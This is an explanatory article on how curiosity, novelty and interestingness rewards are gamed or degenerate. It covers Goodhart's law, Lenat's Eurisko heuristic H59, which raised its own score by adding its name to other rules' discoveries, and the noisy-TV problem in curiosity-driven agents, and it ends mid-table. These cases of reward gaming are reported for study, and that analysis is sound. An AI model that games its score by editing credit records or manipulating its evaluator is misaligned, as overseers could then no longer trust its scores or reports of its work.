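# How curiosity, novelty and interestingness rewards are gamed and degenerate

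## What curiosity, novelty and interestingness rewards measure

Curiosity, novelty and interestingness rewards are scores that steer an AI system towards things that are new, surprising or worth a closer look. Many come from work on programs that learn to play games or control robots, where they encourage exploration. Related scores now help language models choose which hypothesis to test or which research idea to develop. In each use, the score stands in for something harder to measure, and a system can raise the score without achieving that thing.

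Most of these scores are used in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. The program, called the *agent*, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It picks actions using a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible action given what the agent has observed so far. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The surroundings determine the available actions and their effects. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reward, however, has to be written by a designer, who must turn a loosely described aim into a number.

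### Why designers add them

The simplest reward for a task is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. This reward is accurate but very sparse. An agent that must make thirty correct left-or-right choices in a row, and chooses at random, succeeds about once in a billion attempts. Every other attempt earns zero, which gives no hint about which choices were better. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that random exploration in such settings yields no informative experience. Designers therefore add a reward for exploring well.

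Exploring beyond what the present task requires may also be useful. Animals often explore just to learn about their environment. Still and Precup argue in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning* that this is useful because the environment may change, and an animal that knows more than it currently needs can adapt.

A machine could derive true statements from the axioms of mathematics one after another, but a mathematician would count almost none of them as mathematics. A system that generates research results therefore has to select among them. This is difficult because, as Gangloff (2026) stresses in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, the system has to make the selection when it produces a result, before anyone has used it.

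How well a result's worth can be judged early depends on the kind of result. Gangloff examined Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors mark some entries as main results. A statistical model that used only features available once a theorem had a proof ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one in 78% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Adding data on how often later proofs used the theorem did not improve the ranking. For definitions, the ranking was right in only 61% of pairs with early features and 68% with data on later use. People value a definition for the theorems it makes possible, and those theorems do not yet exist when someone proposes it. A score that works for theorems may therefore fail for new concepts.

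### How the bonus enters the total

An *intrinsic reward* is a reward that the system computes from the agent's own experience or knowledge, such as its surprise, and not from success at an outside task. (Psychologists use the term differently.) Designers usually add it to the outside reward:

r = r_outside + b × r_intrinsic

The weight b sets how much exploration is worth in units of task reward. Yu and colleagues write the same idea as λ × r_intrinsic + (1 − λ) × r_outside. Dividing by 1 − λ gives the formula above with b = λ/(1 − λ), and this does not change which policy is best because it rescales every reward by the same positive factor. Some designers train on the intrinsic reward alone. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) lists this practice alongside the bonus.

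Even a small weight b can let the intrinsic reward exceed the task reward. Suppose a game gives 1 point for reaching the exit and nothing else, and b is 0.01. An agent that earns an intrinsic reward of 1 on each of 200 steps collects 2 points from wandering, twice what it would get for reaching the exit. Discounting changes these figures but doesn't remove the problem. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most methods do nothing to keep the bonus consistent with the long-term outside return.

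### What each score computes

A *curiosity reward* is an intrinsic reward for encountering what the agent cannot yet predict, or for getting better at predicting it. A *novelty reward* is given for differing from what came before. An *interestingness objective*, the broadest term, is any score meant to identify which discoveries, tasks or ideas are worth pursuing. Six families of score recur.

| Score | Rule | High when |
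|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | −log₂ q(o), where q(o) is the probability that the agent's model gave to observation o | the model thought the observation unlikely |
| Visit count | 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of earlier visits | the agent has seldom or never been there |
| Learning progress | E_before − E_after, the model's error before and after it learns | the model is improving fast |
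| Distance from past behaviour | (1/k) × Σ d(x, xᵢ), the average distance from x to its k nearest predecessors | the record holds nothing similar |
| Change of belief | Σ p_new × log₂(p_new/p_old), summed over the possible worlds | the evidence moves the agent's beliefs a long way |
| Language-model judge's rating | J(x, H), the number a language model gives for how new or interesting x is, in view of a history H | the judge rates x highly |

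Under the prediction-error rule, an observation that the model gave a probability of 1/2 earns the agent 1 bit of reward, and one that it gave a probability of 1/8 earns 3 bits. Other versions use the squared difference between the predicted and actual next state. A fair coin earns 1 bit on every toss forever, even though more tosses never improve the forecast. This causes the noisy-television problem, in which an agent stays in front of a source of endless randomness.

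The count bonus falls as a place becomes familiar, from 1 on the first visit to 1/2 on the fourth and 1/10 on the hundredth. Camera images and game screens rarely repeat exactly, so a plain count would stay near zero. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes the usual remedy, a pseudo-count. A predictor assigns the observation a probability before and after learning from it, and the size of the change indicates how many similar observations the predictor has, in effect, already learned from.

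Novelty and surprise are easy to confuse. A coin that lands heads for the hundredth time is mildly surprising but not new. The next identical room along a corridor may be new without being surprising. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) measures them separately and adds the results. Its novelty term is a neural network's error in reconstructing the current image, and its surprise term is the error in predicting what comes next.

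Learning progress rewards the fall in prediction error rather than the error itself. The agent now gets no reward from the coin, because its forecasts are as poor after a thousand tosses as before them. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) describes this step in the field as a shift in curiosity from what surprises an agent to what the agent is coming to understand. Compression progress, a close relative, rewards the agent when an updated model can describe the same history more briefly.

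Distance scores depend on the measure d. A designer chooses which features of a behaviour d compares, and two behaviours that differ only in other features count as the same.

Change of belief, also called information gain, starts from probabilities over ways the world might be and rewards evidence for shifting them. The exact formula matters. Viteri and colleagues consider an agent that does not know the values of four fair random bits. It can see all four at once, or it can see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the full view and 3 for the partial one, so seeing more earns more, as it should. Suppose instead that the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the sixteen possible worlds. Each single bit halves the number of remaining possible worlds and earns exactly 1, so the partial view earns 3. The full view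 raises the true world's probability from 1/16 to certainty in one step and earns 1.875. Under this rule the agent does best by learning less, because it is rewarded for the number of its updates.

A *language-model judge* is a language model that a designer has prompted or trained to score or compare outputs. The designer can ask it for a rating in ordinary words instead of writing a formula. In *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?*, a judge model named Jev receives a new experience and a record of earlier ones, then rates how unfamiliar the new one is. This rating is added to the total reward as the bonus. However, the rule that turns an experience into a number is inside the judge, where nobody can read it.

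Some measures of interestingness favor opposite behavior. Still and Precup describe a two-state world in which the agent sets the probability of switching states, anywhere from 0 to 1. Once the agent knows how this world works, prediction error is highest when it sets the probability to one half, which makes the next state as random as possible. They instead measure interestingness as predictive power, the information that the current state and action carry about the next state. By that measure, the best policy picks at random between 0 and 1, the two settings whose outcome is certain.

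### Proxies, gaming and degeneration

All of these scores are *proxies*, measurable quantities that a designer uses in place of the true objective. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a proxy misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. A misspecified proxy can still be useful early in training, when a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality. Stronger optimisation then pushes the system towards outputs unlike those the designers used to build the evaluator, where superficial features dominate the score.

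This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law and retells a story from colonial India, which may not be historical, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras because they wanted fewer live ones. People bred cobras to kill, and the country ended up with more of them than before. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed, and that harm becomes more likely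 if very large gaps are not too rare.

*Gaming* a score means raising it by exploiting how it is computed, without producing what it was meant to measure. British hospitals once had a target of seeing emergency patients within four hours. The ISRF essay *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* reports that Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found hospitals gaming this target. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances until staff could be sure of meeting the limit, since the clock started only at admission. Others put trolleys in hallways and relabelled them as beds. Both tactics helped hospitals meet the target, but neither in itself got patients seen any sooner.

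In *degeneration*, the system earns the score exactly as the designer defined it, without any such trick, but its behaviour settles into a worthless pattern. Someone who resolves to read something new every day could keep that resolution by scrolling through a news feed all year, yet might learn almost nothing.

Gaming and degeneracy need different repairs. Tighter measurement helps against gaming; the hospital clock, for example, could start when the ambulance arrives. It doesn't help the reader of the news feed, who already has a correct count but needs a different resolution. Neither term implies intent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), summarizing earlier work, describes the gap between proxy and target as a property of the proxy. For automated research, it places the fault in the evaluator, the component that scores the agents' output.

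### What the scores leave out of research value

*Research value* is what a piece of research is worth once it is done. It depends on whether the claims are true, whether they matter, whether the work is feasible, and how useful it is to others. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition of creativity that requires both novelty and value. They warn that novelty without value produces arbitrary or incoherent ideas.

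Counts and distances measure only newness. A false claim that nobody has made before is as far from the record as a true one, and an impossible experiment may be further away than a possible one. If the record holds only the agent's own history, an agent that rediscovers a textbook theorem earns the full reward. Gangloff adds two examples from mathematics where novelty and value differ. A reformulation that shortens many proofs is very valuable but adds no new fact, while a dull generalisation is new but its proof is a routine adaptation of an old one.

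Prediction error at least requires that something happen in the world, but a broken instrument or a programming mistake can also produce a surprising reading. Prediction error also doesn't measure whether the surprise is important. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine whose alarm may or may not ever ring. The agent can either check at the start whether it will ring, or keep running a display of random digits drawn from a probability distribution it already knows. Rewards for surprise favour the display, and so do count bonuses over a long enough run.

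Learning progress and change of belief come closer to measuring understanding, because they reward only what the agent can learn. But a bit of information about a trivial subject earns as much reward as a bit about an important one, so an agent can earn steady reward by memorising a telephone directory. Both rewards depend on truth only through the agent's model and evidence, so an agent with faulty data can earn a large reward for becoming confident of something false.

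A language-model judge can consider all four parts of research value because a designer can ask about them. But when it rates an untried idea, it has only a description of the idea, so its answers about truth and feasibility are predictions of what the work would reveal.

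## Eurisko: a rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built two early programs that had no outside task and worked on whatever they scored as promising. The first, AM, explored elementary mathematics and was the subject of his doctoral thesis in the mid-1970s. The second, Eurisko, also explored its own rules. One of the rules it produced reached almost the highest possible score without discovering anything.

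### How AM scored mathematical concepts

AM started with 243 *heuristics* and some simple ideas about sets. A heuristic is a rule of thumb with an if-part that describes a situation and a then-part that suggests what to do in it. One of AM's heuristics applied to any function with an extreme kind of output, such as a very small set, and suggested studying the inputs that lead to it.

Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, applies this heuristic to the function that lists a number's divisors. It suggests looking at the numbers with zero, one, two (the primes) and three divisors. Other heuristics then sort the numbers from 1 to 1000 into these groups, reject the first two groups as too small, and find the surprising regularity that every number with three divisors is a perfect square.

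A program that generates concepts this easily needs a way to choose among them. *Components for the WORTH part of a Being* (1975), a design note from AM's development, sets aside 90 bits of memory for judging a concept. Five bits hold its aesthetic interest, from 0 ("ugh!") to 31 ("wow!"), and another five hold its usefulness. Other fields record when AM created the concept and how much computing time it has spent on it. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), confirm that AM's own heuristics evaluated its discoveries for both utility and interestingness, so both judgments came from inside the program.

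### Why AM seemed to work

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) attributes AM's rediscovery of prime numbers and arithmetic to the way AM represented concepts, rather than to its scores being good at recognising valuable mathematics. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it, and made new concepts by editing these tests. For instance, the test for a set of sets checks that the object is a set and that each of its members is also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives the test for a list of lists, which is also a meaningful concept.

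Such edits worked well because Lisp can express many common mathematical ideas in a line or two, so a small change to one useful idea often produces another. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look much more like a fluke. As AM built new concepts from old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and editing them produced fewer useful results.

This makes AM's results weaker evidence that its interestingness scores worked, because even a poor score will select some good candidates when a large share of them are worthwhile.

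In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Ritchie and Hanna argued that the claims in Lenat's thesis did not match its details of the program. In their view, the published heuristics did not fully account for some of the steps behind AM's discoveries, so a reader could not tell how much came from general rules and how much from Lenat's own programming.

*Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* attributes some of the later criticism to misunderstanding, because the thesis described AM in informal pseudocode. In their reply, Lenat and Brown emphasise representation, the form in which a program stores its concepts, and ask "where the meaning really resides" in AM's discoveries. This answers part of the criticism but also concedes something to it, since Lenat had chosen Lisp and people supplied the mathematical reading of AM's output.

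### Heuristics that work on heuristics

AM could not invent powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) therefore added two steps to AM's cycle of gathering data, finding patterns and forming conjectures: making new heuristics from hindsight and, more rarely, changing how the program represented its knowledge. Eurisko implemented this plan.

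In the first attempts, many heuristics had an if-part or then-part more than a page long, and editing such a large block of code almost always broke it. Lenat then divided the code among many small named fields, called *slots*, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3. After that, edits produced a high proportion of usable rules.

Eurisko stored each heuristic the same way it stored a number or a spaceship, as a *unit* made up of slots with values. One slot might hold a test for whether the heuristic applied, and another might list the tasks it would propose. The *Worth* slot held a score from 0 to 1000. Other slots recorded which person typed the unit in or which heuristic made it.

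Eurisko could score a thing in the world separately from the unit that described it. The unit for an energy gun in a space wargame had a Worth of 100, because the gun performed badly in simulated battles, but a MyWorth of 400. MyWorth measured how useful the unit had been to Eurisko's own work, combining computing time, fruitful edits and interesting analogies in one number.

### How Eurisko chose its work

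Eurisko ran three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic, such as number theory or games, and worked on it for minutes, hours or, rarely, days of computing time. The middle loop chose a task from that topic's agenda, a list ordered by priority. Before starting the top task, Eurisko checked whether the reasons for it still held. If the task's rating had fallen below the next task's, Eurisko put it back in the list and considered the next one. The inner loop chose heuristics relevant to the task and ran them. After each stage, Eurisko reviewed and recorded what had happened, including the time used and any new units.

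Lenat (1981) logged a session on 20 March that shows how Eurisko handled tasks and credit. Eurisko had no examples of perfect squares, so heuristic H7 proposed a task to find some, with a priority of 825. The task stalled because Eurisko had no record of squaring any numbers. Heuristic H10 then proposed applying the squaring function, with a priority of 824. This produced 200 results, and Eurisko returned to the first task and found examples of perfect squares. Each task had a field called CreditTo, which named the heuristic or heuristics responsible for it.

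Worth affected what Eurisko did next. In the code for heuristic H1 in this log, the priority of a new task is the average of H1's Worth and the Worth of the unit that the task concerns. If H1 had a Worth of 700 and the unit 500, the task would get a priority of 600. Raising H1's Worth to 999 would lift the priority of the same task to about 750.

Worth also affected survival. One heuristic in the log has the short description "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". After a task that creates new units, this heuristic finds their creators whose earlier products have led nowhere, and deletes any whose Worth has fallen to 175 or below.

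### H59 and its share of the credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko synthesised, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat reports that he was excited but could not at first see what the rule did so well. After monitoring it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat does not give the formula that turned credit into Worth, so the example below is invented. Every rule starts with a Worth of 500. A rule listed as a discoverer of a conjecture gains 50 points if the conjecture's Worth is above 800 and loses 50 if it is below 300. Rules A, B and C make all the conjectures.

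| Invented conjecture | Its worth | Rule that made it | Discoverers on record | Worth of H59 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | A | A, H59 | 550 |
| 2 | 200 | A | A | 550 |
| 3 | 850 | B | B, H59 | 600 |
| 4 | 150 | B | B | 600 |
| 5 | 950 | C | C, H59 | 650 |
| 6 | 250 | C | C | 650 |

Rules A, B and C each end at 500, where they started, because each made one good conjecture and one bad one. H59 has gained 150 points, and seven more good conjectures, from any rule, would take it to 1000. It never loses points for a bad conjecture because it adds its name only after a conjecture has received a high score.

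Splitting a fixed reward among the credited rules would not solve the problem. If two rules split the 50 points, H59 still gains 25 each time, while A, B and C, which made the discoveries, each fall to 475.

This is a simple case of gaming. Worth was meant to measure a rule's contribution, but H59 raised its own Worth by changing the record Eurisko used to calculate it.

### What the protected meta-level did

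Lenat found this kind of trick particularly difficult to prevent. A programmer might add a check that removes the name of any rule that did not help produce the conjecture, but Eurisko's rules could modify that check too. A rule that disabled it would regain the unearned credit and rank above rules that left it alone. A second check to guard the first would have the same weakness.

Lenat's solution was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He does not list its contents, but to stop H59 it would have to control either the record of discoverers or the calculation that turned that record into Worth.

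Locking some code probably did Eurisko little harm. Lenat originally represented the control loops as units so that the program could improve them, but he reports that its changes to its own control code always caused bugs.

Even with the lock, rules can earn undeserved credit in other ways. Protected bookkeeping can establish that a rule ran during a successful task, but not easily that it contributed to the success. A rule that performed some trivial step in every task could legitimately appear on many records.

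The value of the conjecture itself can also be influenced. In the March 1981 code, H1 calculates the worth of each conjecture it makes partly from its own Worth, and the code for this calculation is in one of H1's editable slots. Protecting only the list of discoverers would leave the calculation editable.

Repetition could also inflate scores, without any rule altering another rule's credit. Lenat (1981) logged another session on 24 March in which Eurisko made the same conjecture about heuristic H5 six times in a row. The next task was to find more specialised versions of H5. It had a priority of 1000 and cited one of these conjectures "and 15 other reasons". A similar task for H1 earlier in the session was based on one conjecture and had a priority of 709. The repeats probably came from variants of H1, since several near-identical variants had each proposed the same kind of task in the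 session of 20 March.

A system can game even a fully protected evaluator through the material the evaluator receives. For example, a model trained to generate research ideas got its judge to supply the idea.

### A rule against machine-made rules

Lenat describes a second bug, which he considered even stranger. During what he calls an ill-advised experiment, Eurisko produced the heuristic that all machine-synthesised heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to eliminate, which ended the problem.

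Lenat calls this lucky, because the order of deletion decided the outcome. If Eurisko had reached this heuristic last, it could have lost everything it had learned about making rules. *The Nature of Heuristics* reports that Eurisko had synthesised more than 300 heuristics about heuristics by 1982.

H59 raised the score that kept it in the system, so it would have stayed until someone intervened, whereas the second rule marked itself for deletion. Eurisko had no safeguard that reliably caught either kind of fault.

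### Why H59 needs no intention

Variation and selection are enough to explain H59's behaviour. Eurisko produced many altered copies of its rules and favoured those with a high Worth, so a copy that happened to add its own name to valuable conjectures would rise in Worth. The rule did not need a goal or any representation of the scoring system.

The archived logs show that Eurisko's variation reached the parts of the code that a rule would need changed to get free credit: its score, the name it credited and the value of its conjectures. Eurisko often chose the slot to edit at random. On 20 March, it swapped rule names inside H1-11, a variant of H1, and the code printed afterwards credits H1-2 for the tasks that H1-11 proposes. On 24 March, it changed the Worth of a copy of H1 from 711 to 535. Another edit altered the line that assigns a worth to each new conjecture, so that the number went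 into a slot called Worth-2 instead. None of these three edits gave a rule free credit.

H59 would have required only a small change to Eurisko's existing rules. H1 already contained an instruction to write its own name in the credit field of the tasks it proposed. Attaching a similar instruction to the condition that some rule has made a valuable conjecture produces the behaviour Lenat describes. A small change also fits his remark that H59 was one of the first heuristics Eurisko synthesised. Selection only had to promote the rule once it existed, rather than shape it gradually.

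Lenat reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He noticed H59 because of its score of 999. A rule that added its name to other rules' discoveries less often and settled at a score of 700 might have lasted longer.

The same kind of search could be useful when the designer wanted loopholes. In 1981 and 1982, Eurisko designed fleets that won a national tournament of the wargame Traveller, although nobody involved with the program had played the game before the first tournament. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

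Lenat acknowledged that most such findings concerned the fine structure of the rules and had little to do with real naval design, which was acceptable because he wanted to win the tournament. H59, however, exploited a loophole in the score that was supposed to identify good rules. Lenat divided the credit for the 1981 win about 60/40 between himself and Eurisko, which reflects how his own judgment corrected the program's scores throughout.

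### How far the record can be checked

The account of H59 comes from a single paragraph by Lenat, who wrote the program. He does not print the rule's code, date the episode or say how many conjectures the rule claimed. He had some reason to tell a striking story about his program, although this one also reveals a serious flaw in its scoring. The logs show editable credit records and random changes to scoring code, which makes the account plausible but doesn't confirm that H59 existed.

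For decades, outsiders could not examine Eurisko's code. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding it in November 2023 in SAILDART, an archive of backup tapes from Stanford's AI laboratory. Lenat had said that he kept no copy, and a password had protected his archived files until his death. The Eurisko files were harder to separate from other material than the AM files were. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on a modern revival of the Interlisp system, with instructions.

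Neither programmer reports finding H59 or the protected meta-level. The rules used early in the two March 1981 logs mostly have low numbers, such as H1 and H12, and machine-made variants have names such as H1-5. The name H59 does not fit that pattern. It may come from a different version of Eurisko, or Lenat may have changed the name. He also ran the Traveller searches on Xerox computers, so the Stanford tapes may not include every version.

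Researchers could still test the mechanism by adding a rule like H59 to the recovered program by hand, letting the program run, and checking whether the rule's Worth climbs and whether other rules ever remove it. Finding out how often Eurisko produces such a rule on its own would take many runs, and the answer would apply only to the version that survives.

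## The noisy television: an agent held by unpredictable noise

H59 raised its score by altering the record the score was based on. A reward can also go wrong while every part of it works as designed. In the noisy-television problem, an agent rewarded for its prediction errors gets stuck watching random noise. This problem is almost as old as the idea of rewarding a program for curiosity.

### Reward for mistakes

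In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a curious agent in which a *world model* learned to predict what the agent would sense next and a *controller* chose the actions. The controller received reward whenever the world model made a mistake.

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) explains how this should work. The controller learns to bring about situations that the world model predicts badly. As the model learns from those situations, its errors shrink and the reward falls. The controller then gets "bored", as Schmidhuber put it, and moves on to something the model cannot yet predict.

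The same paper points out that if part of the environment is random, the model will keep making mistakes there however long it trains. The controller keeps being rewarded for those mistakes, so it concentrates on that part even though the model can't be expected to improve. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the model's improvement instead of its error.

Schmidhuber later wrote in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that his first design "implicitly and optimistically assumes" that the model will improve wherever its error is high. This assumption fails when what the model is predicting is random or too complicated for it to learn.

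### From white noise to a remote control

A later paper, *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), compares an agent that always stays in the dark with one that faces a screen of white noise. The agent in the dark soon predicts everything it sees, while the agent at the screen can never predict the noise. Schmidhuber calls both situations boring because neither offers anything to learn. A reward for prediction error would also be low in the dark, but it would be highest at the screen.

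*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) credits Schmidhuber's 2010 paper with the example of an agent watching white noise on a television. That television is noisy whatever the agent does. A 2018 version adds a remote control that lets the agent switch to a random channel. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls the first kind state noise and the second kind action-triggered noise. The remote control mattered because Pathak and colleagues had designed a curiosity reward to ignore noise that the agent could not influence.

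### Ignorance and noise in the same number

Prediction error mixes two quantities. Suppose an observation o varies at random around an average μ with variance σ², and the model predicts the value p. The expected squared error is

E[(o − p)²] = (μ − p)² + σ²

This follows from writing o − p as (o − μ) + (μ − p) and squaring the sum. The cross term averages to zero because o equals μ on average.

The term (μ − p)² is the *reducible* error. It comes from what the model has not yet learned, and training can bring it down to zero. The term σ² is the *irreducible* error, which comes from noise and remains even when the model makes the best possible prediction. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* uses the statistical names *epistemic uncertainty* for the first source of error and *aleatoric uncertainty* for the second. A curiosity reward should depend only on the reducible error, but the agent observes only the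 sum of the two errors.

If a screen shows 1 or 0 according to the toss of a fair coin, μ is 0.5 and σ² is 0.25. A model that predicts 0.8 has an expected squared error of 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. A model that has learned all there is to know predicts 0.5 and misses by 0.5 on every toss, so its squared error is still 0.25.

This screen now stands beside a corridor that the agent has never seen. The agent's reward is the model's error. The model already assigns heads and tails equal probability, and its error in the corridor halves with each visit.

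| Visit | Reward in the corridor | Reward at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

From the fourth visit on, the screen gives more reward per visit than the corridor. The corridor's total reward can never exceed 2, however often the agent returns, while the screen's total passes 2 on the ninth visit and keeps growing.

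Adding more corridors delays the problem only if they are close. Suppose another unseen corridor lies ten steps away, through places that give almost no reward because the agent already knows them. Walking there and visiting it twice takes twelve steps and yields a reward of about 1.5, while twelve steps at the screen yield 3. The agent gets more reward by staying at the screen, even though the new corridor contains everything left to learn.

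The logarithmic form of the reward has the same weakness. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that an agent with a perfect model still receives an expected reward equal to the entropy (a measure of randomness) of what happens next. A television button that picks one of three equally likely pictures therefore gives about 1.6 bits of reward per press, and one that picks from thirty equally likely pictures gives about 4.9 bits.

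An outcome can have this effect without being truly random. Burda and colleagues list a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model and hidden information as other causes. Schmidhuber's 2010 paper gives the digits of π as an example. A short program can compute them, but a simple statistical learner that sees only the last few digits does no better than guessing. A screen showing the digits would hold an agent that learns this way just as well as one showing coin tosses.

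### How the Intrinsic Curiosity Module works

Agents that learn from images see a lot of unpredictable detail. Pathak and colleagues describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent cannot predict where each leaf will appear in the image, so a reward for errors in predicting individual pixels would stay high, even though the leaves do not affect anything the agent does.

Their *Intrinsic Curiosity Module*, or ICM, tries to remove such detail before it measures the error. They wanted the reward to respond to things that the agent controls, and to things that can affect the agent, such as a vehicle with another driver. It should ignore everything else. The module works as follows:

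1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the current observation s and the next observation s′ into two lists of numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′). These numbers are the *features*. In the original experiments an observation consisted of four small grey images, and each list had 288 numbers.
2. An *inverse model* looks at φ(s) and φ(s′) and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts both the inverse model and the encoder to improve this guess. The features therefore come to contain whatever reveals the agent's actions, and the encoder gains nothing by recording the leaves.
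3. A *forward model* receives φ(s) and the action that the agent actually took, and predicts φ(s′).
4. The agent receives the forward model's error as its reward, r = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(s′) − actual φ(s′)‖², where η sets the scale.

With two features and η = 1, a prediction of (0.2, 0.5) and an outcome of (0.6, 0.2) would give squared differences of 0.16 and 0.09, and a reward of half their sum, 0.125. The encoder and both models keep learning while the agent acts, so the reward for a familiar, predictable event shrinks.

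Burda and colleagues note that features learned with this filter may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. These may include the vehicle with another driver.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze based on the game Doom, where the only task reward was 1 point for reaching a goal. They replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. Starting 270 steps from the goal, the ICM agent still achieved a perfect score. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels solved the same maze without the noise but did much worse with it.

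The agent in this test had no control over the noise, so the noise revealed nothing about its actions. Giving the agent a remote control would probably defeat the filter. If the picture changes only when the agent presses a button, the inverse model can use the change to identify the agent's action. Training then pushes the encoder to represent the screen, and the forward model has to predict an unpredictable picture.

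### The maze with a television

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues, including three of the four people who developed ICM, tested a switchable television in another maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It received 1 point for reaching the goal and no other task reward.

Without a television, agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal in any trial. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers tried both the features that ICM learns and *random features*, which come from a network that keeps its random starting values.

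They then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both sets of features, but with long enough training the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

Later accounts often leave out this recovery. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, write that a surprise-driven agent would eventually stay in front of the television forever. That is correct for the thought experiment, where surprise is the only reward. In the maze experiment the agent also had a task reward, and if it stumbled on the goal often enough, it could learn to seek it. The results support the claim that the television can greatly delay the agent and make its success unreliable, but not that it traps the agent permanently. The experiment is also small, since the study's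 curves normally average three training runs.

Burda and colleagues built this maze because they had not seen the problem in any of their games. A designer who tested the reward only on those games would have had little reason to suspect the problem.

### Good play from curiosity alone

The study's main finding was favourable to curiosity. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. They also removed the signal that a game has ended, which can reveal the real objective. In Breakout, for example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each moment it stays alive will achieve a high score.

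The researchers used the game scores only to evaluate the agents. The curious agents outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games with ICM's features and in 70% with random features. Over most of training, the figures were about 71% and 67%. Random play is easy to beat, but the curious agents sometimes scored comparably to agents that trained on the score itself. In Super Mario Bros., an agent training on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels.

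In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. As more bricks disappear, the remaining pattern gets more complicated and harder to predict, which earns the agent more reward. Losing the game brings back the full wall of bricks, which the agent has seen many times and can predict easily. An agent that seeks surprise will therefore keep the ball in play and collect points along the way.

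Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents do well in games partly because designers arrange for new things to appear as the player makes progress. In such a game, prediction error is a good proxy for playing well. The proxy was imperfect even in games, however. In Pong, the games grew longer while the score levelled off, which suggests that the agent was maximising the number of bounces rather than winning. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play.

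The agent no longer had to make progress to be surprised, because it could stay in one room and keep getting surprise from the television.

### Screens that travel with the agent

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) ran a larger set of television tests in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, with 30 training runs for each method. Their agents searched for a goal in three-dimensional mazes whose layouts changed every time. An agent earned 10 points whenever it reached the goal, then restarted from a random place. It sometimes started in the same room as the goal in the easier version, but never in the harder one.

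A random picture filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view. In some tests, the agent could press a button to replace it with another from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal pictures. In others, the quarter showed random dots, which changed either at every step or only when the agent pressed the button. The table gives the average score for agents trained with PPO, a standard method, on the task reward alone, and for agents that also received the ICM reward.

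| Screen | Easier maze, task reward only | Easier maze, with ICM | Harder maze, task reward only | Harder maze, with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 23.8 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
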